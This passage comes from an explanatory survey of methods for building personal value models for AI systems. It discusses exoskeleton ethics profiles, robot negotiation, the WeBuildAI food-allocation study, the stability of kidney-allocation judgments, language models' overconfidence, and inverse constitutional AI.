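Donati and colleagues explain in their 2026 paper that Floridi's hard ethics includes the moral principles that shape and challenge laws, so it can require someone to break a law. His soft ethics concerns what people ought to do beyond what the law requires. Donati and colleagues knowingly widen soft ethics to include the freedom to choose by one's own priorities, whatever those are, so a selfish profile is as acceptable as a generous one. They compare this freedom to a free press, which is valuable whatever it prints, and accept that their approach is only as good as the laws around it. Under a bad law, H(s) may include cruel actions or exclude the one action Maya believes she must take, and her exoskeleton could not help her break that law.

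People also disagree about whether particular values are hard or soft ethics. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) counts safety as hard ethics but privacy and fairness as soft, even though *The Challenge of Human Dignity* uses European data-protection law as its example of hard ethics. De Sanctis and colleagues concede that hard and soft ethics are sometimes impossible to separate. *The Challenge of Human Dignity* treats "first come, first served" as default soft ethics, while Memon and colleagues treat it as hard ethics. If it were a rule that no user could override, nobody could give up their place in a queue, a freedom the project set out to protect.

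The fruit scenario has the same difficulty. In the original questionnaire, people answered whether they would "steal" the fruit, and a yes could indicate a "law defying" disposition in the 2024 model. That disposition would have no effect in an exoskeleton that permits only lawful actions. The 2026 paper changes "steal" to "grab" and notes that many communities accept the practice. Someone then has to decide for each community whether taking the fruit is in H(s), and Maya's profile doesn't affect that decision.

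Donati and colleagues also give an example with higher stakes, a care robot. They treat a patient's safety as hard ethics, but if forcing her to take a pill would injure her dignity, they treat not forcing her as part of her soft ethics. Many people would say she should have this protection even if she never filled in a profile.

### When two exoskeletons meet

EXOSOUL lists deadlock between users with different preferences among its open challenges, and Memon and colleagues propose negotiation as a solution. In their main example, two robots are taking passengers in wheelchairs through an airport and reach a lift with room for only one wheelchair. One passenger, Alice, is an athlete with an injured leg, and the other, Bob, is elderly and late for his flight. Both have graded their dispositions, such as willingness to give way to elderly people, and have entered their current condition in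 an app.

The robots take turns making offers, each of which gives a reason why its own passenger should go first. The robot that receives an offer judges it by its own passenger's profile:

utility = weight of the other passenger's claim − weight of its own passenger's claim.

The robot accepts if the utility is above zero. Bob's robot first discloses that he is elderly. Alice's profile gives this a weight of 2, against 4 for her own claim, so the utility is −2 and her robot refuses. It replies that she is injured. Bob's robot also refuses, because his gate has changed and his flight is about to board, and it now discloses this emergency. If Alice's profile gives an emergency a weight of 3, the utility becomes 2 + 3 − 4 = 1, and her robot lets Bob go first.

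The robots disclose conditions step by step, so they reveal only what the negotiation requires. The result can also change with the setting. In a hospital corridor, Bob gives way because his profile for that setting puts an injured person's medical needs above his own.

If the robots run out of offers, a fixed rule applies, such as first come, first served. In the experiments, pairs of robots agreed in more than 73% of scenarios and took 0.67 seconds on average. These figures show that the software works, but not that passengers would have been happy with the outcome.

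The acceptance rule also favours selfish people. If Bob's profile gives no weight to anyone else's needs, his robot will never accept an offer, while a generous passenger's robot often will. If both passengers are generous, the robot that makes the first offer gets the lift, because the other accepts at once. Since passengers enter their own conditions, anyone in a hurry has a reason to claim an emergency.

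Memon and colleagues also let the passengers take back control and settle the matter themselves. That may well be the best solution at a lift, but passengers in two self-driving cars can't easily talk to each other.

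## WeBuildAI: stated rules against rules learned from choices

Exosoul's researchers have not yet tested whether people would recognise a profile as their own. An older project tested this for one narrow decision, who should receive donated food. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes how people connected with a Pittsburgh food charity built models to vote on their behalf. Many built two models, one that a program learned from their choices and one whose rules they wrote themselves, and then picked the one that represented them better.

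The charity, 412 Food Rescue, takes surplus food from shops and caterers and finds volunteers to drive it to food pantries, shelters and similar organisations. On a busy day each of its dispatchers had to match more than 100 donations with recipients. They often chose whichever recipient was convenient, and a fifth of the organisations received 70% of the donations. Sending more food to poorer areas might mean longer drives, and the staff were unsure how to balance need against distance.

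The study began with three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six donors and six volunteers. A couple who answered together counted as one volunteer. The people who eat the food had no models of their own, so staff at the recipient organisations represented their interests.

Every model used the same eight factors: travel time, the recipient's size, local food access, income and poverty, the time since its last donation, its recent total and the type of food. The researchers took these from earlier interviews and left out addresses and types of organisation, which might indicate clients' race, gender or age and bias the answers. Leaving these out imposed an ethical principle on every model before anyone had answered a question. It also meant that nobody's model could favour shelters over after-school clubs, even for a good reason.

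In the first session, participants made 40 to 50 pairwise comparisons, choosing which of two invented recipients should get a donation. A program learned weights from their choices. In the second session, participants wrote a scoring rule by giving points to different levels of each factor, then tried it on three to five pairs and adjusted it. Thirteen participants later made another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain their learned models.

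The program combines the models' rankings using the Borda rule, which gives a recipient more points the higher a model ranks it. The program gives the staff's models the most weight and recommends the highest-scoring recipients to a human dispatcher.

When the researchers replayed 1,760 past donations, the models' combined vote spread food more evenly than the dispatchers had and sent more of it to poorer areas. It also shortened the median trip from 6.15 miles to 5.5. These results are encouraging for the charity, but they don't show that any one model resembled the person it represented. Eight of the 23 people modeled had left the study before comparing their two models.

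### The Thurstone–Mosteller model

The learned models assume that a person gives each option a score, called its utility, and that the score wobbles a little from one moment to the next. For person i and option x,

U_i(x) = β_i · x + ε.

Here x is the list of the option's features, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and β_i is the person's list of weights. The dot stands for the same weighted sum as in the earlier formula for Maya's candour. The last term, ε, is a random error, drawn afresh each time from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The person picks whichever option has the higher utility at that moment, so the probability that they choose x over y is

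P(x over y) = Φ((β_i · x − β_i · y) / (σ√2)).

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal bell curve that lies below z, so two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. The formula includes √2 because each option has its own error. The earlier formula assumes a slightly different error curve. Lee and colleagues tried both and found the normal curve predicted better.

WeBuildAI interprets utility as how much a person thinks a choice benefits society, rather than how much it benefits that person. The weights therefore express the person's ethical views, at least if they answer with society in mind. A volunteer who dislikes long drives might instead favor short ones for their own convenience.

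Suppose Maya also drives for the charity, and two pantries differ on only three factors. The weights below are invented.

| Factor | Maya's weight | Pantry A | Pantry B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time (out of 60 minutes) | −2 | 15 minutes = 0.25 | 45 minutes = 0.75 |
| Local poverty rate (out of 60%) | 3 | 12% = 0.2 | 48% = 0.8 |
| Time since last donation (out of 12 weeks) | 1 | 3 weeks = 0.25 | 9 weeks = 0.75 |

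Pantry A scores −0.5 + 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.35, and pantry B scores −1.5 + 2.4 + 0.75 = 1.65. If σ is 1, the probability that Maya picks B is Φ(1.3/1.414), or about 82%. If she minded travel twice as much, with a weight of −4, B's lead would shrink to 0.3 and the probability to about 58%.

The program infers the weights from Maya's answers. It starts with trial weights and adjusts them repeatedly to make her actual answers more probable. When her model votes, it ranks recipients by β_i · x, without the error term.

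Several participants favoured medium-sized organisations over both small and large ones, a preference that a linear model cannot express. The researchers tried adding squared terms, which reproduced such preferences better but predicted answers slightly worse, because the program had more weights to learn from the same few answers. They therefore kept the linear model. That is a sensible choice for a model that only votes, but a model that advised Maya would give her a wrong account of her own reasons.

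### Which model predicted better

Before the third session, participants answered 50 comparisons that had not been used to build either model. The table shows the share of answers that each model matched for the 14 participants with complete results. The averages and differences are calculated from the published figures.

| Participant | Learned model | Written rule | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
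| Staff member F2 | 92% | 68% | +24 |
| Donor D2 | 86% | 68% | +18 |
| Recipient R2 | 90% | 76% | +14 |
| Volunteer V1 | 90% | 76% | +14 |
| Donor D4 | 78% | 68% | +10 |
| Recipient R1 | 90% | 80% | +10 |
| Volunteer V3 | 92% | 82% | +10 |
| Recipient R3 | 78% | 70% | +8 |
| Staff member F3 | 92% | 86% | +6 |
| Recipient R5 | 94% | 92% | +2 |
| Recipient R7 | 74% | 74% | 0 |
| Volunteers V4 (the couple) | 78% | 82% | −4 |
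| Volunteer V6 | 68% | 88% | −20 |
| Volunteer V5 | 56% | 80% | −24 |
| **Average** | **83%** | **78%** | **+5** |

The learned models did better on average, but this is weak evidence that learning from choices is the better method. With only 14 participants and such varied results, the difference could easily be due to chance (a paired t-test on these figures gives a p-value of about 0.2). Lee and colleagues make no general claim about which method is more accurate.

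The learned model was also often the last one built. If someone wrote a rule, thought about it and then answered another 100 comparisons, only the learned model reflected their latest views. The test may also have helped the learned models because it used the same kind of question they were trained on. A test that asked people to judge a whole month of deliveries might have favoured the written rules.

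V5's result is the oddest. Her learned model matched 28 of her 50 answers, while guessing would match about 25. But her written rule matched 40 of the same answers, so she was not answering at random. The problem may have been in the earlier answers used to train the model. Lee and colleagues noticed that learned models tended to be less accurate when people said they had applied their rules inconsistently.

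### Which model people chose

In the third session, a researcher showed each participant both models as graphs, labelled only X and Y. The participant saw how well each model had predicted their answers, and went through every case where the models' choices differed from each other or from the participant's. Of the 15 people who reached this session, 10 said the learned model represented them better and five chose the rule they had written. A split at least this uneven would happen about 30% of the time if people had no preference. Their choices were also not independent of the accuracy test, because they had just seen the scores.

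Some participants who chose the learned model thought it balanced the factors with more nuance. Four of the five who chose their written rule said it covered everything that mattered to them and left out what didn't, whereas the learned model included things they disagreed with, such as that bigger organisations always deserve more.

The fifth, R2, worked at a shelter and food pantry. He chose his written rule, although it had matched 76% of his answers and his learned model had matched 90%. He thought policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case decisions, and he did not trust his own answers to the comparisons.

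F3, who worked for the charity, instead chose her learned model, because travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. The model gave more weight to travel time, while her written rule favoured poorer areas. She said that the comparisons had made her think about day-to-day operations and the scoring rule had made her think about ideals. She liked the rule as a way to push herself beyond operational thinking.

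A designer who picked models only by how well they matched people's choices would have given R2 the wrong one, and a designer who always trusted stated principles would have given F3 the wrong one. Asking participants to choose after seeing both models comes closer to finding the values they endorse, because each could reject a habit or an ideal. But people can also endorse a model that predicts their choices badly.

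In *Participatory Algorithmic Management* (2021), Lee, Nigam and colleagues asked 25 shift workers to rate how much various factors mattered, first in their own schedules and then in deciding fairly which colleague should get a shift. The workers then made about 30 comparisons on each topic, saw the weights learned from those comparisons beside the ones they had stated, and chose between the two.

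| Topic | Workers who chose the learned weights | Average accuracy of the learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Own schedule | 15 of 25 | 56% |
| Fair allocation of shifts | 21 of 25 | 84% |

The schedule models were barely more accurate than a coin toss, yet most workers preferred the models' weights to the ones they had stated themselves. The researchers report that workers looked mainly at whether the weights seemed right and less at the models' accuracy. Maya could similarly approve a plausible list of her values that has little to do with how she decides. The fairness models are more reassuring, and their subject is closer to ethics.

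### How well people know their own weights

A person's written rule might differ from the one learned from their choices simply because they don't know what drives those choices. Psychologists have tested this on decisions that aren't about ethics, with mixed results.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, each described by nine attributes, and then report how much weight they had given each attribute. On average, these reports correlated with the weights fitted to their choices at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in one of films, where 1 would be a perfect match. Other people who saw all the same choices estimated the weights less accurately, which suggests that the choosers knew something about their weights beyond what their choices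 showed.

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about choosing a high school. Across four studies, the average correlation between the weights people stated and the weights fitted to their choices ranged from 0.34 to 0.54, and the two sets of weights favored different schools in 16% to 21% of decisions. Some of the mismatch comes from the measurement, since even simulated people with perfect self-knowledge averaged only 0.79 in the first study, compared with 0.52 for real people.

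The two sets of correlations aren't directly comparable. Morris and colleagues calculated theirs within each person, across the nine attributes, while Cash and Oppenheimer calculated theirs across people, one attribute at a time. Morris and colleagues also had 100 choices per person instead of 14, and they allowed for shortcuts such as considering only one attribute. Only 40% of their participants seemed to weigh everything as the Thurstone–Mosteller model assumes. This suggests that some apparent ignorance may come from fitting the wrong model to people's choices.

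Both studies asked what weight people *had* given to something, whereas the food charity's participants wrote down what weight it *should* have. F3 could explain exactly why her two models differed, so a gap between a person's stated rule and their recorded choices does not show that they lack self-knowledge. The person may know their habits well and want to change them.

### Following a value or helping to make it

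Writing the rule also changed what some people believed. In his first comparisons, the volunteer V1 sometimes favoured small organisations and sometimes large ones. When he had to assign points, he decided that an organisation's size should not matter. He then answered the new comparisons partly to check whether he could apply that rule consistently, and the program learned from those answers.

If V1 had no settled view about size at the start, the first model could accurately reflect only his wavering. The final model could match a definite belief, but only because building it had helped him form one. Lee and colleagues intended this because, like GenEth's designers, they wanted participants to reach a reflective equilibrium.

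The case for this approach is that people form many of their values by thinking about them, and V1 would probably stand by his decision. A model trained on his first 50 answers would have preserved an inconsistency that he was glad to remove. Removing it seems a clear improvement for an adviser or a voting model.

The objection is that the designers gave him much of what he reasoned with, since they chose the factors, the form of the rule and the order of the tasks. V1 called writing the rule "robotic", while many participants found the comparisons emotional because they brought real organisations to mind. Everyone did the comparisons first. Someone who began by writing a rule might have defended it from then on, but Lee and colleagues did not vary the order to test this.

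A model's output can also influence the person it is supposed to describe. In the 2021 study, one worker first said that total hours and a steady number of days mattered most to her. Her learned model ranked weekday work first and total hours second to last, and she agreed with it when she saw the weights. Another worker looked at the schedules the AI had ranked for him and said that one factor was "more important to me now". Both workers may have discovered what they valued all along, or they may have deferred to a machine, the shift in authority that Bonagiri and colleagues warn about.

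Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by showing some people a model with deliberately altered weights. If people endorse the altered model as readily as the real one, their endorsement is weak evidence of their values. Neither study tried this.

The problem is more serious when the system makes suggestions. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) presents a chat system that learns what a person means by a value such as respect. The person watches a simulated farm worker pick apples and says whether it behaved respectfully. A language model then suggests a rule that could explain the answers, such as that the worker should stay in its own orchard, and other things to consider, such as whether the worker steals apples or picks up rubbish. In studies with 30 people, the system captured their individual definitions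 more accurately than simpler methods.

These prompts could have helped Leo, whose rule about refused treatment left out the benefit to the patient. They could also lead him to add a consideration he would never have thought of himself and only half believes. A designer can at least record which parts of a rule came from the person and which from a suggestion, and ask the person about the suggested parts again later.

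Asking again would be wise in any case. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) found that four of 20 people changed their opinions within a single interview about kidney allocation. IFOW, a research institute that studies work, repeats a warning from Delgado and colleagues about "fossilised preference models", which keep applying a person's outdated preferences. V1 could reread his rule in a year and quickly change the points for size, but he would have to answer a new set of comparisons to change his learned model.

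### When each method suits

The better method may depend on how clear the person's view is to begin with. Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, asked 37 people with no programming experience to build personal filters for YouTube comments about gun control. Each person first marked 100 comments as "keep" or "remove" to test the filters against. They then spent 15 minutes on each of three methods: labelling examples, writing keyword rules and writing instructions for a language model.

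The three methods did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. Written instructions caught more of the comments that people wanted removed, 21 percentage points more than labelling and 23 more than keyword rules. The language model was an early version of GPT-4, so a current one might do better. Participants had no clear favourite, and several combined methods, such as by pasting examples into their instructions when they could not put a distinction into words.

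Participants found labelling easiest when they had only a feeling about what they disliked, keyword rules when they had a specific topic in mind, and instructions when their view was clear but general. But when people label examples, they can't tell what the program has learned. One participant worried that if all the bad comments happened to mention Texas, the filter would start removing comments about Texas.

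Maya could therefore use both approaches for her twin. She knows that it should never promise a date she has not checked, so she can write that as a rule. She is much less sure how blunt it should be with a junior designer, so she could start by choosing between pairs of replies. She should then check the weights that the program learns, because if the blunt replies she liked were also short, it may have learned to favor short replies rather than blunt ones.

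## Kidney allocation: models of judgments that change

If Maya's twin learns how blunt to be from the replies she picks, its bluntness will depend on how she felt that day, and she might pick differently next week. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) measured how often people change their answers about a decision with much higher stakes. They asked members of the public which of two patients should get the only available kidney, and repeated some of the questions in every session.

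### The same question again

The two studies each had up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs of fictional patients per session. The researchers recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, and analysed the answers of the 19 and 52 who completed at least half of the 600 questions. In the second study, the patients could differ in the years of life they would gain from a transplant, their elderly dependents, their time on the waiting list, the hours they could work afterwards and their weight.

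The same six pairs of patients appeared in every session. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the features so that people would be less likely to recognise the pairs. Three of the pairs had an obvious answer, and the researchers designed the other three to divide people. In one contested pair, patient A would gain 10 years of life, has one dependent and has waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no dependents and has waited three years. A is underweight and B is obese, but B could work longer hours. Across all sessions, 53% of the answers favoured A.

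People gave their own usual answer about 99% of the time on the obvious pairs, and 86% to 88% of the time on the three contested pairs in the second study. In that study, 47 of the 52 people changed their answer to at least one repeated pair. The paper's summary gives a rate of change of about 10% to 18% on contested pairs, but the averages for the individual pairs that actually divided people range from 10% to 14%.

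*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, found much the same. It analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions, with eight features per patient. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients.

Carelessness doesn't explain these changes well. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, people saw a window for confirming each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. Leaving out quick answers did not make the rest more consistent. On the contested pairs, people took longer when they gave their less usual answer. For the pair described above, they averaged 13.7 seconds for that answer and 9.1 for their usual one. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain much either, since the patients in one of the obvious pairs differed in all five features.

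The best predictor of whether a person's answer would change was how close the decision was. Boerstler and colleagues fitted weights to each person's choices and used them to score both patients. On contested pairs, the closer the two scores, the more often the person's answer changed (a correlation of 0.43 between the gap and stability). Because they fitted the weights partly to the repeated answers, some of this link could be circular. The follow-up fitted the weights only to the other pairs and still found that people were less consistent on close decisions.

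### Models from different days

Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. As a benchmark, they did the same for simulated people who followed one fixed rule perfectly. The table shows how often, on average, two models agreed when both were random forests, which combine many decision trees.

| Models compared | First study | Second study |
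|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 81% | 80% |
| Simulated person with a fixed rule, different sessions | 88% | 89% |
| Different people, all sessions combined | 75% | 73% |

The benchmark falls short of 100% because 60 answers are too few to recover even a rule that is followed perfectly. Real people fell further short, which Boerstler and colleagues take as evidence that people's way of deciding changes from one session to the next. But models of someone with steady values who wavered on close decisions would also disagree.

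The gap between the first and last rows is small, but it understates how much more people resemble themselves than strangers. The researchers trained the models of different people on all of each person's sessions, and the models of the same person on one session each. With less data, the same-person models contain more error.

### The ceiling on fidelity

Unstable answers limit how well any personal model can match a person's choices. Suppose Maya favours patient A 86% of the times she sees a particular pair of patients. A model that always answers A will match her 86% of the time, and no model with a fixed answer can do better on that question, however much data it learns from.

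Copying her inconsistency makes the match worse. If a model picks A at random 86% of the time, it matches her when both pick A or both pick B:

0.86 × 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.14 ≈ 0.76.

By the same arithmetic, Maya's answers on two different days would match only 76% of the time, so the fixed model predicts her answer better than her own earlier answer does. A model could beat the 86% ceiling if it took the occasion into account, for example that she favours B when she is tired. It would then match her choices more often, but only by reproducing the effect of her tiredness, which she might not want from a model that acts for her.

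The ceiling depends on how contested the questions are. It would be about 93% for a test with equal numbers of obvious and contested pairs, and about 99% for a test with only obvious ones. An accuracy figure for a personal model therefore means little unless its maker also reports how consistently the person answers the same questions. Boerstler and colleagues' random forests reached 91% and 89% accuracy on average in the two studies. Most of the questions were random pairs that nobody saw twice, so it is unclear how much more accurate the models could have been.

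The measured ceiling is also slightly too high, because luck alone can make one answer more frequent. Someone who tossed a coin for all 20 showings of a pair would give their more frequent answer about 59% of the time on average.

A model that predicts a person's choices as accurately as possible can still misrepresent them. If Maya picks patients like A 55% of the time, then in 100 such cases she would give 45 kidneys to patients like B, but the most accurate fixed model would always pick patients like A and give patients like B none. This matters little if the model is only used to predict her answers, but if it is used to allocate kidneys, it turns her slight preference into an absolute rule.

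### Noise, a change of mind and indecision

How often someone gives their usual answer does not show why they sometimes give a different one. The table shows three ways Maya might answer the same question ten times.

| Her answers, in order | Usual answer | Likely explanation | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A A A A B A A A A A | 90% | Noise, such as a lapse of attention | Keep answering A |
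| A A A A A B B B B B | 50% | A change of mind | Check with her, then answer B |
| A B B A B A A B A B | 50% | Indecision | Say that the decision is close and leave it to her |

The last two rows have the same percentage but require different models. A model that always repeated her latest answer would match eight of the next nine answers in the second row but only two of nine in the third. So the ceiling applies to a model with a fixed answer, and a model that updates when she changes her mind can exceed it.

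In a follow-up study, Keswani and colleagues found that people with steady answers tended to rely on fewer features in later sessions. Their choices alone don't reveal why. They may have been tired and looked only at what mattered most, in which case a model should learn from their earlier, more careful answers. Or they may have worked out what they cared about, in which case the later answers are the better guide.

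Other people kept using many features and changing their answers. If they had not yet formed a view, the researchers suggest asking them more questions and waiting for their views to settle. If they preferred to think through each case afresh, a model could follow their current preferences but should point out the inconsistencies to them.

In the follow-up, Keswani and colleagues also trained a neural network on each person's choices. For the 153 people with the least stable answers and the least stable session models, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher than for the 147 who were stable on both. The ceiling on accuracy makes some difference of this kind inevitable. But for the unstable group, a network trained on one session also usually made more errors the more questions the person had answered since. Steady noise would have kept the error rate level, so the way these people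 decided probably changed, for good reasons or bad. The study covered only about two weeks, and values may change much more over years.

Indecision can also come from consistent views. Boerstler and colleagues point out that someone who sees two patients as equally deserving may choose either one on different days. The choice still matters to the patients, however. A hospital that considers two claims equal could hold an open lottery, which is easier to defend to the losing patient than a model's unexplained choice.

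### Matching answers and matching reasons

In the interviews where four of 20 people changed their opinions, Keswani and colleagues also asked participants to explain their choices. The interviews included two of the pairs on which Boerstler and colleagues' participants had often changed their answers. Six of the 20 were unsure of some of their judgments. Several wanted more information about the patients and said it might change their decision.

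Ten of the 20 treated some feature in a way that a simple weight cannot express. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. One explained that a child's suffering at losing a parent is enormous whether one child or two are affected. Suppose Maya agrees. She nearly always favours a patient with one dependent over a patient with none, but is indifferent between one dependent and two. A linear model has to treat both differences alike. In the formula used earlier for Maya's candour, a weight of 2 per dependent gives an 88% chance of choosing the patient with more dependents in both cases. A weight of 1 gives 73%, which is too low for the first choice and too high for the second.

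Other people ranked the features and moved to the next only if the patients were close on the first. One person looked at years of life first and considered dependents only if the years were similar. Some said dependents mattered only if they were young. Others gave each patient points for the features in their favour. Most people thought assigning weights described their method well, but they could rank the features only roughly and could not give precise numbers.

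Two people can also give the same answer for different reasons. Some interviewees favoured patients who had waited longest because they thought it was fair, and others because a long wait means years on dialysis, which is dangerous. Suppose Maya holds the first view and Leo the second. Both choose a patient who has waited seven years over one who has waited two. If they learn that the second patient is deteriorating quickly, Leo would probably switch and Maya might not. A model that has learned only that both give weight to waiting time would not predict this difference.

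A model can therefore match every recorded answer and still fail on a new kind of case. Any explanation it gave for a decision would also be false. One interviewee worried that an AI would not share their thought process and so might rank the patients' needs differently.

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, tried to capture more of this reasoning. Their model first learns how the person converts each feature into a score. This conversion may involve a threshold or depend on another feature. The model then combines the scores to compare the patients. They tested it on data from Boerstler and colleagues' two studies and on five simulated people whose rules the researchers had written.

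| Data | Linear model (logistic regression) | Best two-stage model |
|---|---|---|
| First kidney study | 90% | 90% |
| Second kidney study | 89% | 90% |
| Simulated people | 85% | 89% |

The richer model was hardly more accurate on real people's answers, but it sometimes gave a very different account of how they decided. For one participant, dependents and drinking mattered most in the linear model. They also mattered most in the two-stage model, but there a first dependent counted much more than a second, and extra years of life mattered only if the patient had no dependents. The two models matched this person's answers 76% and 78% of the time, so accuracy was little help in choosing between them.

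Cousins and colleagues could check the explanation for one simulated person whose rules they describe in detail, and the two-stage model recovered the thresholds they had built in. A real participant's rules aren't known in advance, so the richer account is a hypothesis. The obvious test is to show it to the participant and ask whether it is right.

Matching someone's reasons matters less for a model that only votes, like those at the food charity. No model should copy every step in a person's thinking. Ignoring a second dependent was a considered moral view for the person who explained it. Another interviewee found it very hard to choose between two patients and, in "a spot of indecisiveness", decided by years of life alone. That may have been only a way to finish making the decision, so Maya's twin should ask her before adopting a similar shortcut as one of her principles.

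### Language models rarely hesitate

A language model used as a personal model might hide a person's indecision. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models, all now old, kidney choices from earlier studies of people. The models agreed with people on Boerstler and colleagues' obvious pairs, but on several of the contested pairs, most models consistently preferred the patient that the majority of people had not chosen.

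In another experiment, people and models could flip a coin instead of choosing a patient. People did so for many kinds of patient pairs, but the models rarely did. Rewording this option, for example as "I need more information", made little difference for most models. A personal model with this tendency would answer confidently for Maya on questions where she would hesitate.

Some of these models made decisive choices that depended on the order in which the patients were described. When the researchers reversed the order, Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its preferred patient in about five of 14 pairs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did not change any. A twin of Maya built on Claude 3.5 Haiku would add the model's inconsistencies to her own.

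Dickerson and colleagues also found that people picked the less popular patient in 17% of answers, while each model did so in 6% or less. This is weaker evidence of rigidity, because it compares answers from many people with repeated answers from one model. A single person who always gave the same answer would look just as rigid. A fairer test of a personal model would compare its repeated answers with those of the person it models.

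The most relevant experiment for personal models used 40 choices from each of 132 people. The researchers put 20 of a person's choices in the prompt and asked the language model to predict the other 20. They also trained two small conventional models on the 20 choices in the prompt. The table shows some results when the only options were the two patients. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Model | Without the person's choices | With 20 choices |
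|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58% | 64% |
| Decision tree | – | 77% |
| Small neural network | – | 82% |

The 20 choices evidently contained useful information about each person, because the small models could use it, though the language models mostly failed to. Newer language models may do better, but anyone who pastes old decisions into a prompt should test whether those decisions have any effect.

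Fine-tuning worked better. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller language models on 30 choices from each person and tested them on the remaining ten. The best model's accuracy rose from 58% to 77% with two options, and from 45% to 66% when people could also flip a coin. The models now flipped coins fairly often, but more than 60% of their flips came where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. The training examples described the patients but not the person choosing, so the models could learn when people in general hesitate but not when a particular person does.

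### What might help

The simplest remedy is to ask the same question more than once. If Maya gives her usual answer 86% of the time, asking her once has a 14% chance of getting a different one. If she answers on three separate days and her lapses are independent, the majority will be her usual answer about 95% of the time. Repeated asking does not raise the ceiling on the model's accuracy, but it gives the model a better chance of reaching it.

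Repeating every question would take too long, so a designer should concentrate on the close ones. Boerstler and colleagues note that these questions are the most informative, because they show where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other, but they also get the least stable answers. They think 80% to 90% stability may be good enough for everyday choices, but for something like kidney allocation, they advise against basing policy on studies that ask people only once.

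Repetition also helps to separate noise from a change of mind, which matters because the two call for conflicting training methods. Some methods give more weight to recent choices, which helps the model follow a change of mind but also makes it more sensitive to answers given on a bad day. Others tolerate noisy answers but may filter out the first signs of a real change. Keswani and colleagues discuss both kinds in the follow-up and conclude that a designer needs to know why a person's answers changed before choosing between them.

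Another option is to let the model abstain. Maya's twin could refer a decision to her whenever its predicted chance that she would choose either option is between 40% and 60%. The link between close scores and changed answers supports this rule, but the link is only moderate, so the rule would miss some unstable answers and refer some stable ones. Dickerson and colleagues' small neural network had somewhat encouraging results. With 20 examples from one person, it correctly predicted their choice of A, B or the coin 76% of the time, although this figure does not show how many of the coin flips it predicted. Abstaining also works only if someone else can decide in time.

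Finally, a designer can ask people for their reasons. If Maya says she switched to patient B because she had overlooked how long he had waited, she has corrected a mistake. If she says she no longer thinks dependents should count, she has changed her mind. Keswani and colleagues suggest adding short interviews to surveys, since full interviews with everyone would be expensive. Maya's explanation may not be accurate, but she can reread it a week later and say whether she still agrees with it.

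## Personal constitutions: written principles for a language model

Unlike a program that learns numerical weights, a language model can use Maya's written explanation of why she changed her answer. A personal constitution is a short list of written principles meant to describe one person's preferences and guide a language model. Maya's might begin with "Tell a junior designer what doesn't work before you praise what does" and "Never promise a date you haven't checked".

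### Instructions and training

The simplest way to use a constitution is to put it in the prompt. As with any written instruction, Maya can read and edit the text, but she can't see how much it affects a given reply.

A developer can instead train the principles into the model. In constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares pairs of answers according to a written list of principles, and training then makes the model more likely to produce the preferred kind of answer. After training, the model no longer needs the list, so deleting a sentence from it has no effect until someone retrains the model. As with fine-tuning on a person's data, only tests can show what the training achieved.

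### From choices to principles

Many people would struggle to write their own constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse the usual direction and derive the principles from choices a person has already made. They look for the constitution c that solves

maximise agreement(p, p_M(c)), with at most n principles in c,

where p is the person's choices between pairs of texts and p_M(c) is the choices that a language model M makes when it follows c. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two match. Their program works in five steps:

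1. A language model sees a chosen text and a rejected one and proposes rules of ten words or fewer that might explain the choice. It does this for every pair, usually with two prompts, one of which asks for rules that favour bad traits.
2. The program groups rules with similar meanings.
3. It picks one rule at random from each group.
4. The language model applies each remaining rule to every pair and votes for the first text, the second or neither.
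5. The program compares these votes with the person's choices. It discards rules that don't help or that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs, ranks the others by correct votes minus incorrect ones, and keeps the top few.

Suppose Maya has chosen one reply from each of 20 pairs. "Select the reply that names the problem first" applies to 12 pairs and matches her choice in 10, so it scores 10 − 2 = 8. "Select the shorter reply" applies to all 20 and matches her choice in 12, so it scores 12 − 8 = 4. "Select the reply that mentions typefaces" matches her choice in the only pair it applies to, but the program discards it because one pair in 20 is too few.

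Constitutions work much less well without the testing in steps 4 and 5. Findeis and colleagues made one set of 30 artificial choices that always favoured false, useless or rude answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, matched none of these choices without a constitution and 84% with one. When the researchers skipped the testing and filtering, it matched only 31%.

They also used real judgments, with separate pairs for building and testing the constitution. GPT-4o matched 73% of people's majority choices without a constitution and 68% with one. When the researchers reversed every choice, the constitution raised agreement from 27% to 66%. A constitution therefore seems most useful for someone whose preferences differ from the model's. But nobody consistently prefers the worse answer, so the reversed data doesn't show how much a constitution would help a real person with unusual views.

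### Two users of Chatbot Arena

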